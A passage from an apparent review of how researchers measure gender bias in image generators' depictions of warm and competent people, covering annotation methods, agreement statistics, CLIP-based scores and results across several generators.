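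Weinmann and colleagues began every prompt with "color portrait photograph of a". They suspect that this phrase itself affected the gender shown, because colourful portraits may be associated with women. When researchers want to measure the effect of adding a trait, comparing the results with those from a baseline prompt that includes the same phrase removes much of this problem.

The number of pictures limits how precise the result can be. If a generator draws women half the time, the share of women in a sample of 12 pictures will usually be within 28 percentage points of the true share, in a sample of 64 within 12 points, and in a sample of 400 within 5. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) uses 3,200 pictures from four equivalent neutral prompts. Weinmann's team made half of their pictures in March 2025 and the other half four weeks later, in case the first batch reflected a temporary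 quirk of the software.

Researchers then discard pictures they can't use. Naik and Nushi used two programs to screen out pictures without people. Fraser's group left out any picture in which at least one annotator found no cue to gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes a much stricter rule. The researchers generated a new picture whenever any of three annotators was unsure or disagreed with the others, until all three agreed on every picture.

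If researchers keep only the images on which all annotators agree, their results describe only people whose gender is obvious to everyone. This can also change the proportions. Suppose a generator draws 50 women and 50 men, and the annotators agree unanimously on 95 percent of the men but only 80 percent of the women. Women then make up 46 percent of the remaining images. If "competent" makes the generator draw women with short hair and suits, more women might be excluded under that prompt than under the baseline, and it would look as if the word made the generator draw fewer women.

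### What the raters answer

Fraser and colleagues told annotators to answer quickly, from a first impression. "Female" meant that the person "would likely be perceived as female/feminine", so the annotators were predicting how an ordinary viewer would see the person. "Gender neutral" was for people who could pass as either or neither, and "no gender information" was for cases such as a hidden face. Separating these two answers is sensible, since an androgynous portrait shows viewers more about who counts as "sincere" than the back of a head does.

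Naik and Nushi recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The raters first marked whether a picture showed a human, a cartoon or no human, and then gave the person's gender, race and age group. As a guide, the researchers gave them 37 example faces with the correct answers, taken from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 labelled photographs. Worked examples make raters more consistent, partly by teaching them all the same convention.

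Weinmann's team allowed only "woman" and "man", reasoning that a coder could hardly recognise a trans or non-binary person by sight. This is a fair point about identity, but a coder can see that a face looks androgynous, and two categories leave no way to record that. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) also gave its three annotators the options "Other" and "Can't answer".

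When several people rate the same image, researchers have to combine their answers, for example by majority vote. If two raters answer "man" and one answers "woman", the image is labeled "man". If every image in a set were rated this way, the result would be 100 percent men, even though a third of the individual answers were "woman". Three raters choosing between two categories also can't tie, so the final labels never show that the raters were unsure.

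Fraser's group instead scored each answer as +1 for woman, −1 for man and 0 for gender neutral, then averaged the scores. Two answers of "woman" and one of "neutral" give a picture 0.67. This keeps the uncertainty about each picture, but averaging over a whole set can hide it. A set of ten androgynous people averages 0, as does a set of five obvious women and five obvious men, so the average doesn't show whether a set is ambiguous or varied.

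### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who agree on 96 percent of pictures seem reliable, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater says "man" for 70 percent of the pictures. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "man" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time and both would say "woman" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

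κ = (0.96 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.90

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of genders in the pictures. If both raters say "man" for 95 percent of the pictures, chance agreement rises to 0.905, and the same 96 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.58. If every picture for a trait shows a man and both raters say so, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so researchers have to calculate kappa over a mixed set of pictures.

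Fraser and colleagues report agreement on gender (kappa) of 0.92 for DALL-E 2, 0.84 for Midjourney and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. They attribute the lowest figure to less realistic pictures. Agreement on skin colour was much lower, between 0.54 and 0.64. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a study of occupations, four annotators who had "ambiguous" as a third option reached 0.82 for gender on pictures from DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4.

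Weinmann's two coders agreed on every picture they both rated. If they both rated a fifth of the 576 pictures coded for gender, or about 115, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 2.6 percent. An error of that size would hardly affect the study's main results.

### Can software do the rating?

Human raters are slow and cost money, so many researchers use a program instead. Naik and Nushi used both to rate images DALL-E 2 generated from trait prompts. For gender, the human raters' answers had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a classifier trained on FairFace.

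This is strong support for the classifier, though weaker than it looks. Correlation measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, so a classifier that undercounted women by ten points for every trait could still have a perfect correlation of 1. The comparison also wasn't fully independent, because the workers had learned the task from FairFace examples and the same classifier had helped to decide which pictures contained people. A good result for one program doesn't carry over to others, as Clarifai's trouble recognising women shows.

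More recent studies often use vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) used one to classify 965 pictures of people at work. On a sample of 140, it agreed with one human rater 96.4 percent of the time (kappa = 0.92). Most disagreements involved unclear cues, such as an obscured face, and in these cases the human was more willing to guess. The model only had to decide whether the person was a man, so "not a man" covered both women and people whose gender was unclear. A second human rater would have made the check more convincing. The evaluation software came from Contreras's own company.

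The wording of the question matters most when the picture is unclear. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) made pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for most of them, and had a person remove any with visible signs of gender. They then tested four small open models. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male or female", all four mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women usually do. The models labeled 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers male, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

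This is a serious problem for a trait study. If the prompt "a reserved person" produces many figures facing away from the viewer, a model forced to choose would count most of them as men, and "reserved" would appear masculine because of the camera angle. Larger models may guess differently, but any model that has to choose will assign a gender to a figure that shows none.

Allowing a third answer helps if researchers report how often the models used it. In *Beyond Content* (2025), three models labelled each picture "male", "female" or "neither", and at least two had to agree. The researchers then left the "neither" pictures out of their percentages, so the results again describe only a selected set of pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a large collection of web pictures, has a related weakness. Its classifier learned "male" and "female" from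 pictures on which three models had all agreed, so its training examples for those labels were the easy cases.

Automated ratings still match human ratings somewhat less closely than human ratings match each other. In *ContextBias* (2026), the average kappa between pairs of human annotators was 0.91, while the kappa between their consensus and an automated system was 0.82. Those figures cover 23 questions about each set of pictures, and the gap may be smaller for gender alone.

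### Comparing pictures without labelling them

Another method avoids gender labels. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the Text-to-Image Association Test, which adapts the implicit association test, a timed sorting task from psychology. Researchers generate pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "a person studying science", and from the same prompt with "man" or "woman" in place of "person". They then measure whether the neutral pictures look more like the "man" pictures or the "woman" pictures.

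The measurement uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture or caption into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and things that belong together get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For a neutral picture x,

association(x) = average similarity to the men's pictures − average similarity to the women's pictures

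The test score is the average association for one topic, such as science, minus the average for another, such as the arts. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the pictures between the two topics 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is larger. They also divide the difference by the spread of the associations to get an effect size called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

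Wang and colleagues checked the machine scores against human judgments. Three students viewed 20 neutral pictures for each of eight topics and chose the better fit between male and female for four topics, and between pleasant and unpleasant for the other four. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.55 between the students' choices and the machine scores, meaning that a little over three-quarters of the pairs were in the same order in both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scores represent human perception properly.

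The students and the machine scores disagreed about which pair of topics showed the larger gender difference. The students matched 75 percent of the science pictures with men, compared with 30 percent of the arts pictures. This 45-point gap was larger than the 35-point gap they showed for career and family. The machine scores showed a small, statistically insignificant effect for science and arts (d = 0.19) and a clear one for career and family (d = 0.64). The students' figures are rough because there were 20 pictures per topic.

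One possible reason is that CLIP's similarity covers the whole picture, including clothes, furniture and lighting. This lets the test work even when no face is visible. But pictures generated for "a caring person" could score as feminine because they have the same soft light as those for "a caring woman", even if half of them show men. Wang and colleagues did not test personality traits, and they acknowledge that CLIP may add its own biases.

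### Rating how warm or competent someone looks

In the methods described so far, the prompt names a trait and raters judge the gender of the person shown. Researchers can also reverse this and measure how warm or competent the person looks, most directly by asking people. *Predicting Social Perception from Faces* (2019) describes training a program on such ratings, using "confident" as a proxy for competence and the reverse of "cold" for warmth. Confidence is closer to assertiveness than to competence, so the program may have learned to recognise self-assured faces rather than capable ones.

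CLIP can produce such scores without human raters. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, used it to study pictures of disabled people. They took the embeddings of prompts with warm words, such as "friendly" and "trustworthy", and averaged them into w₊. They did the same with words such as "cold" and "selfish" to get w₋. The warmth direction and the score of a picture with embedding I are

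d = (w₊ − w₋) ÷ ‖w₊ − w₋‖

warmth score = I · d

The double bars stand for length, so d has a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Competence works the same way, with words such as "smart" and "confident" against "ignorant" and "lazy".

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. If w₊ is (0.6, 0.2) and w₋ is (0.2, 0.5), the difference is (0.4, −0.3). Dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives d = (0.8, −0.6). A picture at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and a picture at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the first counts as warmer.

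Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, take a face's similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" and subtract its similarity to "a photo of a person". They subtract this baseline because CLIP matched even the neutral caption better with some groups than others, best with Asian women and worst with Black men.

They applied this to 18,000 artificial faces in which gender, race, age, smile, lighting and pose varied independently. Lighting changed the scores about as much as age did, and smiling changed them more. If a generator draws smiling women and serious men, the women will probably score as warmer. That would be a real difference in how the generator portrays them, but it wouldn't mean that CLIP scores women's faces as warmer when the expression is the same.

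CLIP scores have no obvious unit, and CLIP was trained on web captions, which may already contain the stereotype. Several generators also use CLIP internally, so they can share its biases. Lichtenberg's team did not check their scores against human ratings. One of their words for low warmth was "cold", which the image generators treated as a temperature, and CLIP could similarly match it to a snowy background.

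### When raters share a stereotype

Raters who agree on the gender shown in an image may all be relying on the same stereotyped cues. In *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* (Bayet, Pascalis and colleagues, 2015), adults sorted 120 photographs of real faces as male or female. Angry expressions made them more likely to answer "male", and nearly all their mistakes were on women's faces. Children of five and six showed the same bias. Computer simulations suggested that the bias arises partly because some features of an angry face resemble those of a man's face.

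A generator asked for a "threatening" person will presumably produce more scowling faces than one asked for a "friendly" person. Raters might then mistake a few of the threatening women for men, and since they would tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement (kappa) would stay high. Apparent competence can also affect gender ratings. In the face study by Oh and colleagues, viewers more often judged competent-looking faces to be male. *What's in a Face?* reports that people see men's faces as angrier than women's, so gender can in turn bias ratings of warmth.

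Raters who mistake women for men probably have little effect on the trait studies, because generated portraits usually include colour and hair, which Bayet's team removed from their photographs. Even if raters took one woman in ten for a man, a true share of 30 percent women would fall only to 27 percent. An error of that size can't make a mixed set of pictures look all-male, but it could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two traits.

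Raters' backgrounds may also affect their ratings. According to *Male or Female?*, girls and women tend to be better at recognising female faces than male ones, and adults in general mistake women for men in sorting tasks. All three of Fraser's annotators were women in their thirties or forties with degrees from Western universities, so they may have mistaken fewer women for men than a mixed panel would have. They also knew the hypotheses, as did Weinmann's coders.

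Most research on differences between raters concerns judgments other than gender. *Just a strange pic* (2025), on the safety of generated pictures, found little difference by gender or ethnicity in how often annotators left comments, but this doesn't show whether they would label a face the same way. *MOS-Bias* (2026), on speech quality, cites research in which averaging hid large differences between groups of raters. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* used annotators of different genders and ethnicities to reduce bias, but settled disagreements by discussion, so the final labels don't show how each annotator first judged an image. Publishing each rater's answers would let others check for such differences. Fraser's group decided not to publish theirs because they didn't want to help anyone build a system that sorts real people by gender or skin colour.

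## Do other and newer image generators show the same pattern?

Since 2022, researchers have tested trait words on about a dozen image generators besides DALL-E 2. The link between competence and men appeared again in three popular generators tested in 2025, though only for the word "competent". The link between warmth and women appears in some systems but not others. Words for unpleasant people, such as "rude" and "dishonest", have led to more images of men more consistently than words for kind people have led to more images of women.

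### Three generators in 2022

Fraser and colleagues made an early comparison of image generators, using pictures from October 2022. They had 12 pictures from each generator for every word in 16 pairs of opposites. They expected words high in agency, such as "dominating", to produce more men than their opposites, and words high in communion, such as "friendly", to produce more women than theirs. To test this, they pooled the pictures on each side. For agency, they compared 72 pictures from six words such as "powerful" with 72 from words such as "powerless".

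Midjourney's third version met both expectations. It drew more men for "high-status", "dominating", "dishonest" and "unpleasant", and more women for "powerless", "friendly" and "likable". Stable Diffusion 1.5 met only the expectation about communion, and it tended to draw light-skinned women for "powerful". DALL-E 2 met neither because it drew mostly men at both ends of each dimension.

Including the beliefs dimension, there were nine tests for gender, and three were significant at the usual 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce at least three significant results less than 1 percent of the time, so some of the differences are probably real. But Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their agency words are more about power and status than ability.

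They also compared each group of words with its opposite rather than with the baseline. This matters for Stable Diffusion because its baseline portraits leaned towards women, but its trait pictures as a whole leaned towards men. Adding almost any of these adjectives seems to have raised the share of men. The difference on communion could therefore mean that words like "dishonest" raised it more than words like "sincere" did, even if no warm words raised the share of women.

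The result for DALL-E 2 seems to contradict Naik and Nushi, who found that it drew only men for fourteen traits. This is partly because the two teams tested different words. Fraser's list has status words such as "wealthy" but neither "intelligent" nor "rational", and it has "friendly" in place of "warm". Naik and Nushi found at least as many women as men for five words, none of which is on Fraser's list. "Friendly" is on both lists, and Naik and Nushi got mostly men for it.

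Sample size also matters. With 72 pictures on each side and about 70 percent men overall, the comparison would often miss a true difference of less than about 20 percentage points. For a single pair of words, with 12 pictures each, even a 35-point difference would usually not be statistically significant. Naik and Nushi had 50 pictures per word. OpenAI had also adjusted DALL-E 2 in 2022 to draw more varied people when a prompt didn't specify their appearance, so the pictures may have depended on when and through which service each team used the model.

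### "Competent" and "warm" in 2025

Weinmann and colleagues provide the best evidence on later systems. They asked DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing), Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1 for images of "a person", "a competent person" and "a warm person". They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, or put them on record beforehand, which makes it harder to present a lucky finding as a prediction. They predicted mostly men for "person", more women for "warm" and more men for "competent". Only the prediction about "competent" was confirmed.

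The table shows the share of women in each set of 64 pictures, made in March and April 2025. The odds ratios for each generator are calculated from the published counts.

| | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" | Odds ratio for a woman, "warm" | Odds ratio for a man, "competent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% | 0.6 | no finite value |
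| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% | 0.9 | 9.03 |

The figure of 9.03 comes from adding up the pictures from all three generators. "Competent person" produced 147 men and 45 women, while "person" produced 51 men and 141 women:

odds ratio = (147 ÷ 45) ÷ (51 ÷ 141) = 3.27 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9.03

The share of men rose from 26.6 to 76.6 percent under the "competent" prompt, so a man was a little under three times as likely. Weinmann and colleagues write that a man was 9.03 times more likely, but that figure is the odds ratio.

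Much of this effect comes from Stable Diffusion XL, which produced women in 56 of 64 images for "person" but in none for "competent person". The Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares each generator only with its own baseline before combining the results, gives an odds ratio of 8.1 for all three generators and 4.0 without Stable Diffusion XL. DALL-E 3 showed the smallest effect, but even that is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent range for its odds ratio is about 1.2 to 5.0.

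Midjourney shows no bias when judged against an even split, but it does when judged against its own baseline. For "competent person", 42 percent of the people it drew were women, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The word "competent" nevertheless halved the share of women relative to the baseline.

Stable Diffusion XL's sudden change from women to men has a parallel in research on occupations. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used software to classify gender in 2,000 of the model's pictures of people in 20 occupations, and it classified 81 percent as men. Men made up 65.5 percent of the pictures even for ten jobs that they treated as historically female, such as librarian and hair stylist. The model therefore draws men for most jobs, although it draws women for "person". "Competent" may work partly like a job title, because the model associates it with photographs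 of people at work. If so, the word would produce men even in a model that had learned only that photographs of workers tend to show men, and nothing about men's abilities. Weinmann and colleagues recorded only gender in their trait pictures, so their data can't show whether this explanation is right.

Another limit is that they used a single word for competence, so these pictures don't show whether "intelligent", "capable" or "rational" would have had the same effect. In DALL-E 2, not all of these words did.

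### Why did "warm" make no difference?

Adding "warm" to the prompt changed the total number of women from 141 to 137, out of 192 pictures. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney already drew women for more than four-fifths of the "person" pictures, which left little room for an increase.

A ceiling can't explain the result in all three generators. DALL-E 3 started from an almost even split, so it had plenty of room to add women for "warm", but it drew two fewer.

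This check isn't very precise, however. With 64 pictures for each prompt, the true change in DALL-E 3's share of women could be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 14. A modest link between warmth and women is therefore still possible, but one as strong as DALL-E 2's is unlikely. DALL-E 2's even split between women and men for "warm" corresponded to an odds ratio of 2.3, and the range for DALL-E 3 ends at about 1.8.

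The word "warm" is a more serious problem, because a generator can take it to mean temperature. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that some of their pictures may have shown people in woolly hats for this reason, and Fraser and colleagues had avoided the word. If half of the "warm" pictures were based on the wrong meaning, any effect of the intended meaning would shrink by about half.

The ambiguity of "warm" can also create an effect. If web photographs of people in scarves and thick jumpers mostly show women, perhaps because clothing shops use more female models, a generator could draw women for "warm person" without associating women with kindness. Ambiguity could therefore explain the earlier findings for "warm" in Bing and DALL-E 2, just as it could explain the null result of 2025. Weinmann and colleagues recommend that future work use words such as "friendly" and "trustworthy", which would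 avoid this problem.

They also describe an earlier study in which two members of the team analysed Midjourney pictures of scientists made in 2023. Prompts with competence words produced men more often than prompts with warmth words. This fits the overall stereotype, but comparing the two kinds of word can't show whether competence words added men or warmth words added women. The 2025 study could separate these effects because it also used "person" alone as a prompt, and it found only that competence words added men.

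### Editing photographs instead of making new ones

*New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces BiasPainter, a method that tests image generators by having them edit photographs of real people. The researchers chose 54 photographs, half of women and half of men, spread evenly over three ethnic groups and three age groups. They asked six systems to edit each photograph with prompts such as "a person who is rude", using 70 personality words. A personality word gives no reason to change someone's gender, so they counted how often the edited picture showed a person of the other gender. They used Face++, a commercial face-analysis program, to classify gender.

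An edit that turns a man into a woman scores +1, one that turns a woman into a man scores −1, and one that leaves the gender unchanged scores 0. A word's score is the average across its edits. The researchers list up to three words with the strongest scores in each direction.

| System | Turned men into women | Turned women into men |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | brave, loyal, patient | arrogant, selfish |
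| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | friendly, brave, sympathetic | clumsy, childish |
| Stable Diffusion XL | modest | grumpy, mean, rude |
| Midjourney | sensitive, tactless, cheerful | rude, grumpy, nasty |
| DALL-E 2 | none listed | ambitious, indecisive, rude |
| InstructPix2Pix | sensitive | grumpy, pessimistic, moody |

These lists offer little support for a link between competence and men. "Ambitious" fits the belief that men are more driven, but "clumsy" and "indecisive" suggest the opposite of an able man, and "brave" turned men into women in two systems. The lists show only the most extreme words, so they could miss a weaker effect for words about ability.

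The results for communion are more consistent. "Friendly", "sympathetic" and "patient" are associated with women, and words for bad-tempered or selfish people with men, in five of the six systems. In Stable Diffusion XL, the words associated with men also had stronger scores, with −0.78 for "grumpy" compared with 0.44 for "modest". Fraser and colleagues had found a similar pattern in new pictures, where words low in communion produced more men in both Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

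Part of this could be an error in judging gender, because when an edit gives a woman a scowl, Face++ may mistake her for a man, as human raters sometimes do. Five annotators checked a sample of edits, and their answers agreed with BiasPainter 90.8 percent of the time across gender, age and skin tone. The researchers don't report how accurate BiasPainter was on angry faces alone.

BiasPainter also has no baseline. It starts with equal numbers of photographs of women and men, but a system that tends to draw women may turn men into women whatever the word. This could explain why "brave" looks feminine in the older versions of Stable Diffusion. It can't easily explain the result for "grumpy" in Stable Diffusion XL. That system drew mostly women for "person" in the 2025 pictures, yet "grumpy" shifted its pictures toward men.

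The scores are also better read as a ranking than as a measure of how often gender changed. If each score were averaged over 27 men and 27 women, it could be at most 0.5, but some words score 1. The scores in the table's source also rise in steps of one ninth, which suggests that each comes from only nine photographs.

DALL-E 2 had the lowest average gender score for personality words, at 0.09, while Midjourney had the highest, at 0.42. This matches the differences Fraser and colleagues found between the same two products. However, a system that changes very little of a photograph gets a low score even if it has strong associations, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Midjourney.

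### Adding a description of mood or manner

People who use image generators often describe a person's mood or manner along with a job. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) looked for descriptions that change the gender of the person in the picture without mentioning gender. Their program uses a language model to write a prompt piece by piece, with several possible continuations at each step. For each continuation, a small classifier uses the image generator's internal activity partway through making a picture to estimate whether the person will look male or female. The program keeps the continuations that are worded naturally and most likely to produce the chosen gender, and repeats this until the prompt is complete.

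Most of the examples come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For "artist" it drew 58 percent men, and adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79 percent. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. A prompt written by a language model for a doctor with "compassionate eyes", a "warm smile" and gently folded hands produced 85 percent women, while the same model's ordinary doctor prompts averaged 33 percent.

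These results fit both halves of the stereotype, since concentration was linked to images of men and compassion to images of women. But the search selects for extreme prompts, and the researchers made only ten pictures per prompt in their main tests. The percentages show how far wording can shift the result, but they are very weak evidence of what typical prompts produce.

"Focusing intently" is also a weak stand-in for competence, because it describes effort and a serious expression, which an image can show more directly than ability. A "warm smile" is likewise a visible expression. The doctor prompt therefore avoids the ambiguity of "warm person", but it shows only that the generator connects women with smiling and gentle gestures, which it might do without connecting them with good intentions.

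The search had less effect on newer models. It raised the average share of men from 55 percent to at most 68 percent in Flux and from 51 to 71 percent in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with the 95 percent it had reached in Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers used a version of the search that required less computation on the two newer models, which may account for part of this difference. When they told the language model to write subtly male-leaning prompts, without any search, Flux drew 81 percent men.

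In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested six models that anyone can download. They asked for portraits of people in five hospital jobs and varied one word describing the portrait, such as "corporate" in "a corporate portrait of a surgeon", with 100 pictures for each combination. Men made up 5 percent of Flux's surgeons when the prompt used "beautiful" and 67 percent when it used "corporate". Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons whichever word the prompt used, and all six models drew only female nurses.

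"Corporate" describes a style of portrait, not a person's character, but its effect suggests how "competent" could lead generators to depict men, if both words call up the same office photographs. Qwen-Image shows why traits can be hard to study in newer models. When a job already produces 100 percent men, adding an adjective cannot reveal a further association with men.

### Traits in nine languages

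Nearly all of this work uses English prompts. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) presents MAGBIG, a benchmark in nine languages. It covers 150 occupations and 20 trait adjectives, with prompts such as "a photo of an ambitious person". The researchers used five multilingual models, made 100 pictures for each prompt, and classified gender with FairFace.

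Their results can't show whether competence words produced men or warmth words produced women, because the main score leaves out direction:

score = average over all prompts of |share of women − 0.5|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. A model that draws 80 percent men for "ambitious" and 80 percent women for "friendly" would fit the stereotype, but it gets the same score of 0.3 as a model that draws 80 percent men for both, which would just have a male default. With 100 pictures per prompt, even a model that chose gender at random with equal odds would score about 0.04.

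On this measure, adjectives produced less bias than occupations. Friedrich and colleagues also describe the adjective pictures as stereotypical, but the average score doesn't show which adjectives went with which gender. Anyone who repeats the test could make the benchmark much more useful for this question by publishing the share of women for each adjective and for "person" alone.

In languages such as German and French, the word for "person" is grammatically feminine even when it refers to a man, so a model might draw more women whatever adjective comes with it. Friedrich and colleagues found no clear relation between a language's use of grammatical gender and the amount of bias. A trait study in French would still need French baseline pictures, because with an English baseline, a trait could look feminine only because of the noun.

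### Opposite defaults in newer generators

The need for a baseline is even clearer in two commercial generators that were current in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports the gender of the people they drew for four prompts with no trait or job, each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each cell in the table shows the percentage of women in 400 pictures.

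| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |

Across all four prompts, Gemini drew 94 percent women and GPT Image drew 29 percent. If "competent" multiplied the odds of drawing a man by 9 in both, about the same as in the combined results from 2025, Gemini would still draw about 92 percent women for "a competent person" and GPT Image about 6 percent. Someone who saw only those percentages would conclude that Gemini associates competence with women and GPT Image associates it with men, even though the word had the same effect on the odds in both.

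The wording of the baseline matters just as much. If GPT Image drew 50 percent women for "a warm person", that would be more than the 36 percent it drew for "a person" but less than the 72.5 percent it drew for "someone".

The warmth half of the stereotype is also almost impossible to test in Gemini with ordinary prompts, because Gemini drew about four men in 400 pictures of "a person". Adding "warm" to the prompt could hardly raise the share of women. Researchers would need thousands of pictures, or a prompt that produces a more even mix of men and women to begin with.

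Newer versions of Stable Diffusion aren't steadily more balanced by gender. Gupta and Brown compared four generations of the model on the same 20 occupations. The share of men was 77.0 percent in version 1.5, 77.3 percent in version 2.1, 81.0 percent in XL and 70.1 percent in version 3 Medium. When they rephrased the same request in five ways, the share of men varied most in version 3 Medium. In a small extra test on five strongly stereotyped jobs, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew 68.5 percent men, compared with 84.5 percent for the Stable Diffusion models.

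Recent audits mostly use jobs and social roles, but results for jobs are a poor guide to results for traits. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, has opposite defaults for "person" and for occupations. *ContextBias* (August 2026) includes tests of roles such as scientist and paramedic in Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Qwen. *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures per prompt into a single face for easy comparison, but its 40 prompts name people such as "a capitalist", "a volunteer" and "a leader".

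A limited search found no study that tested competence and warmth words on the image generators current in late 2026. The newest results it found for the words "competent" and "warm" are from spring 2025 and cover three generators that had successors or strong competitors by the end of 2026.

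## How are men and women portrayed when the prompt names the gender?

Researchers can also name a gender in the prompt instead of a trait, asking for "a woman" or "a man", and look for signs of warmth or competence in the pictures. Any difference they find between the women and the men is presentational bias, because the prompt fixes how many of each appear. The prompt contains no trait word, so this method avoids the double meaning of "warm". But it needs visible cues that can stand in for a trait. Researchers have used smiling, the size of the face in the picture and the tilt of the head, which don't all measure the same thing.

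### What the three cues convey

Smiling is the clearest cue to warmth, but it also affects how dominant someone looks. Weinmann and colleagues cite research in which viewers judged unsmiling faces to be more dominant and people expected women to smile more than men, partly because they saw women as less dominant. Dominance is part of assertiveness, so an unsmiling man may look more forceful without looking more capable.

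Hansen, Niedenthal and colleagues (2024) note in *Gender Differences in the Form and Function of Naturally Occurring Smiles* that people smile to judge others or show status as well as to be friendly. They suggest that men may produce more of the smiles that show status, called dominance smiles, because it is more acceptable for men to convey status. Researchers who only count smiles would treat them all as warm.

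Facial prominence is how much of the visible person the face takes up. In the original 1983 method, researchers divide the height of the face by the height of the whole visible figure. A tight portrait might score 0.7 and a full-length photograph less than 0.2. Men tend to score higher than women in paintings, press photographs, advertisements and profile pictures, a pattern called face-ism. Facial prominence has the most direct link to competence of the three cues, because the size of the face can affect how competent a person seems. Pictures that show more of the body also draw attention away from the person's mind.

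Head tilt can mean two movements. In head canting, the head leans sideways towards a shoulder. Painters showed women this way more than men as early as the fourteenth century, and researchers usually interpret it as a sign of low dominance. In pitching, the chin moves up or down, and the meaning of this movement is less clear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Downward Head Tilt Can Make People Seem More Dominant* describes an experiment in which 101 people judged computer-made figures with neutral expressions. They rated figures whose heads pitched down by 10 degrees as more dominant than those facing straight ahead or upwards. Another researcher told PsyPost, in *Tilting your head can affect judgments of your attractiveness and dominance* (2020), that nobody yet knows how the effect works. Viewers may respond to the tilt as they would to an expression, or the tilt may change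 how tall they think the person is.

### Portraits of "a man" and "a woman"

The second half of Weinmann's study used 768 pictures from the prompts "color portrait photograph of a man" and "color portrait photograph of a woman". Each of the three generators made 128 pictures per gender. Software measured the sideways tilt of the head and facial prominence, defined as the face's share of the picture area. In a check of 30 pictures, this share correlated at 0.87 with the original height measure.

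| | Women | Men | Cohen's d | Where the difference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face as a share of the picture | 10% | 13% | 0.66 | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney |
| Strength of smile (lip curvature) | 16.6° | 14.0° | about 0.8 | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL |
| Sideways head tilt | 7.7° | 5.6° | 0.35 | mostly DALL-E 3, slightly Stable Diffusion XL |

The figure of 0.8 is calculated from the published averages and spreads. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the woman has the stronger smile in about 71 percent of randomly chosen pairs of a woman and a man, the man has the larger face in about 68 percent, and the woman's head tilts further in about 60 percent. The average differences are clear, but women and men overlap a great deal on all three cues.

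Stable Diffusion XL's images showed no gender difference in facial prominence, probably because the word "portrait" in the prompt led to close-ups of the face for everyone. A prompt that left more room for the body might have produced a difference.

The preregistered yes-or-no measure of smiling was the most problematic, because it could hardly show a difference between women and men within any one generator. Every face from DALL-E 3 was smiling, as were 97 percent of those from Stable Diffusion XL, while Midjourney produced two smiles in 256 pictures. The published counts imply that all seven unsmiling faces from Stable Diffusion XL were men's.

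They therefore measured how strong the smiles were by drawing a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, then averaging the angles at the two corners. The average was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 degrees for men. In a mouth 60 millimetres wide with level corners, that puts the midpoint about 9 millimetres below the corners for women and about 7.5 millimetres below for men.

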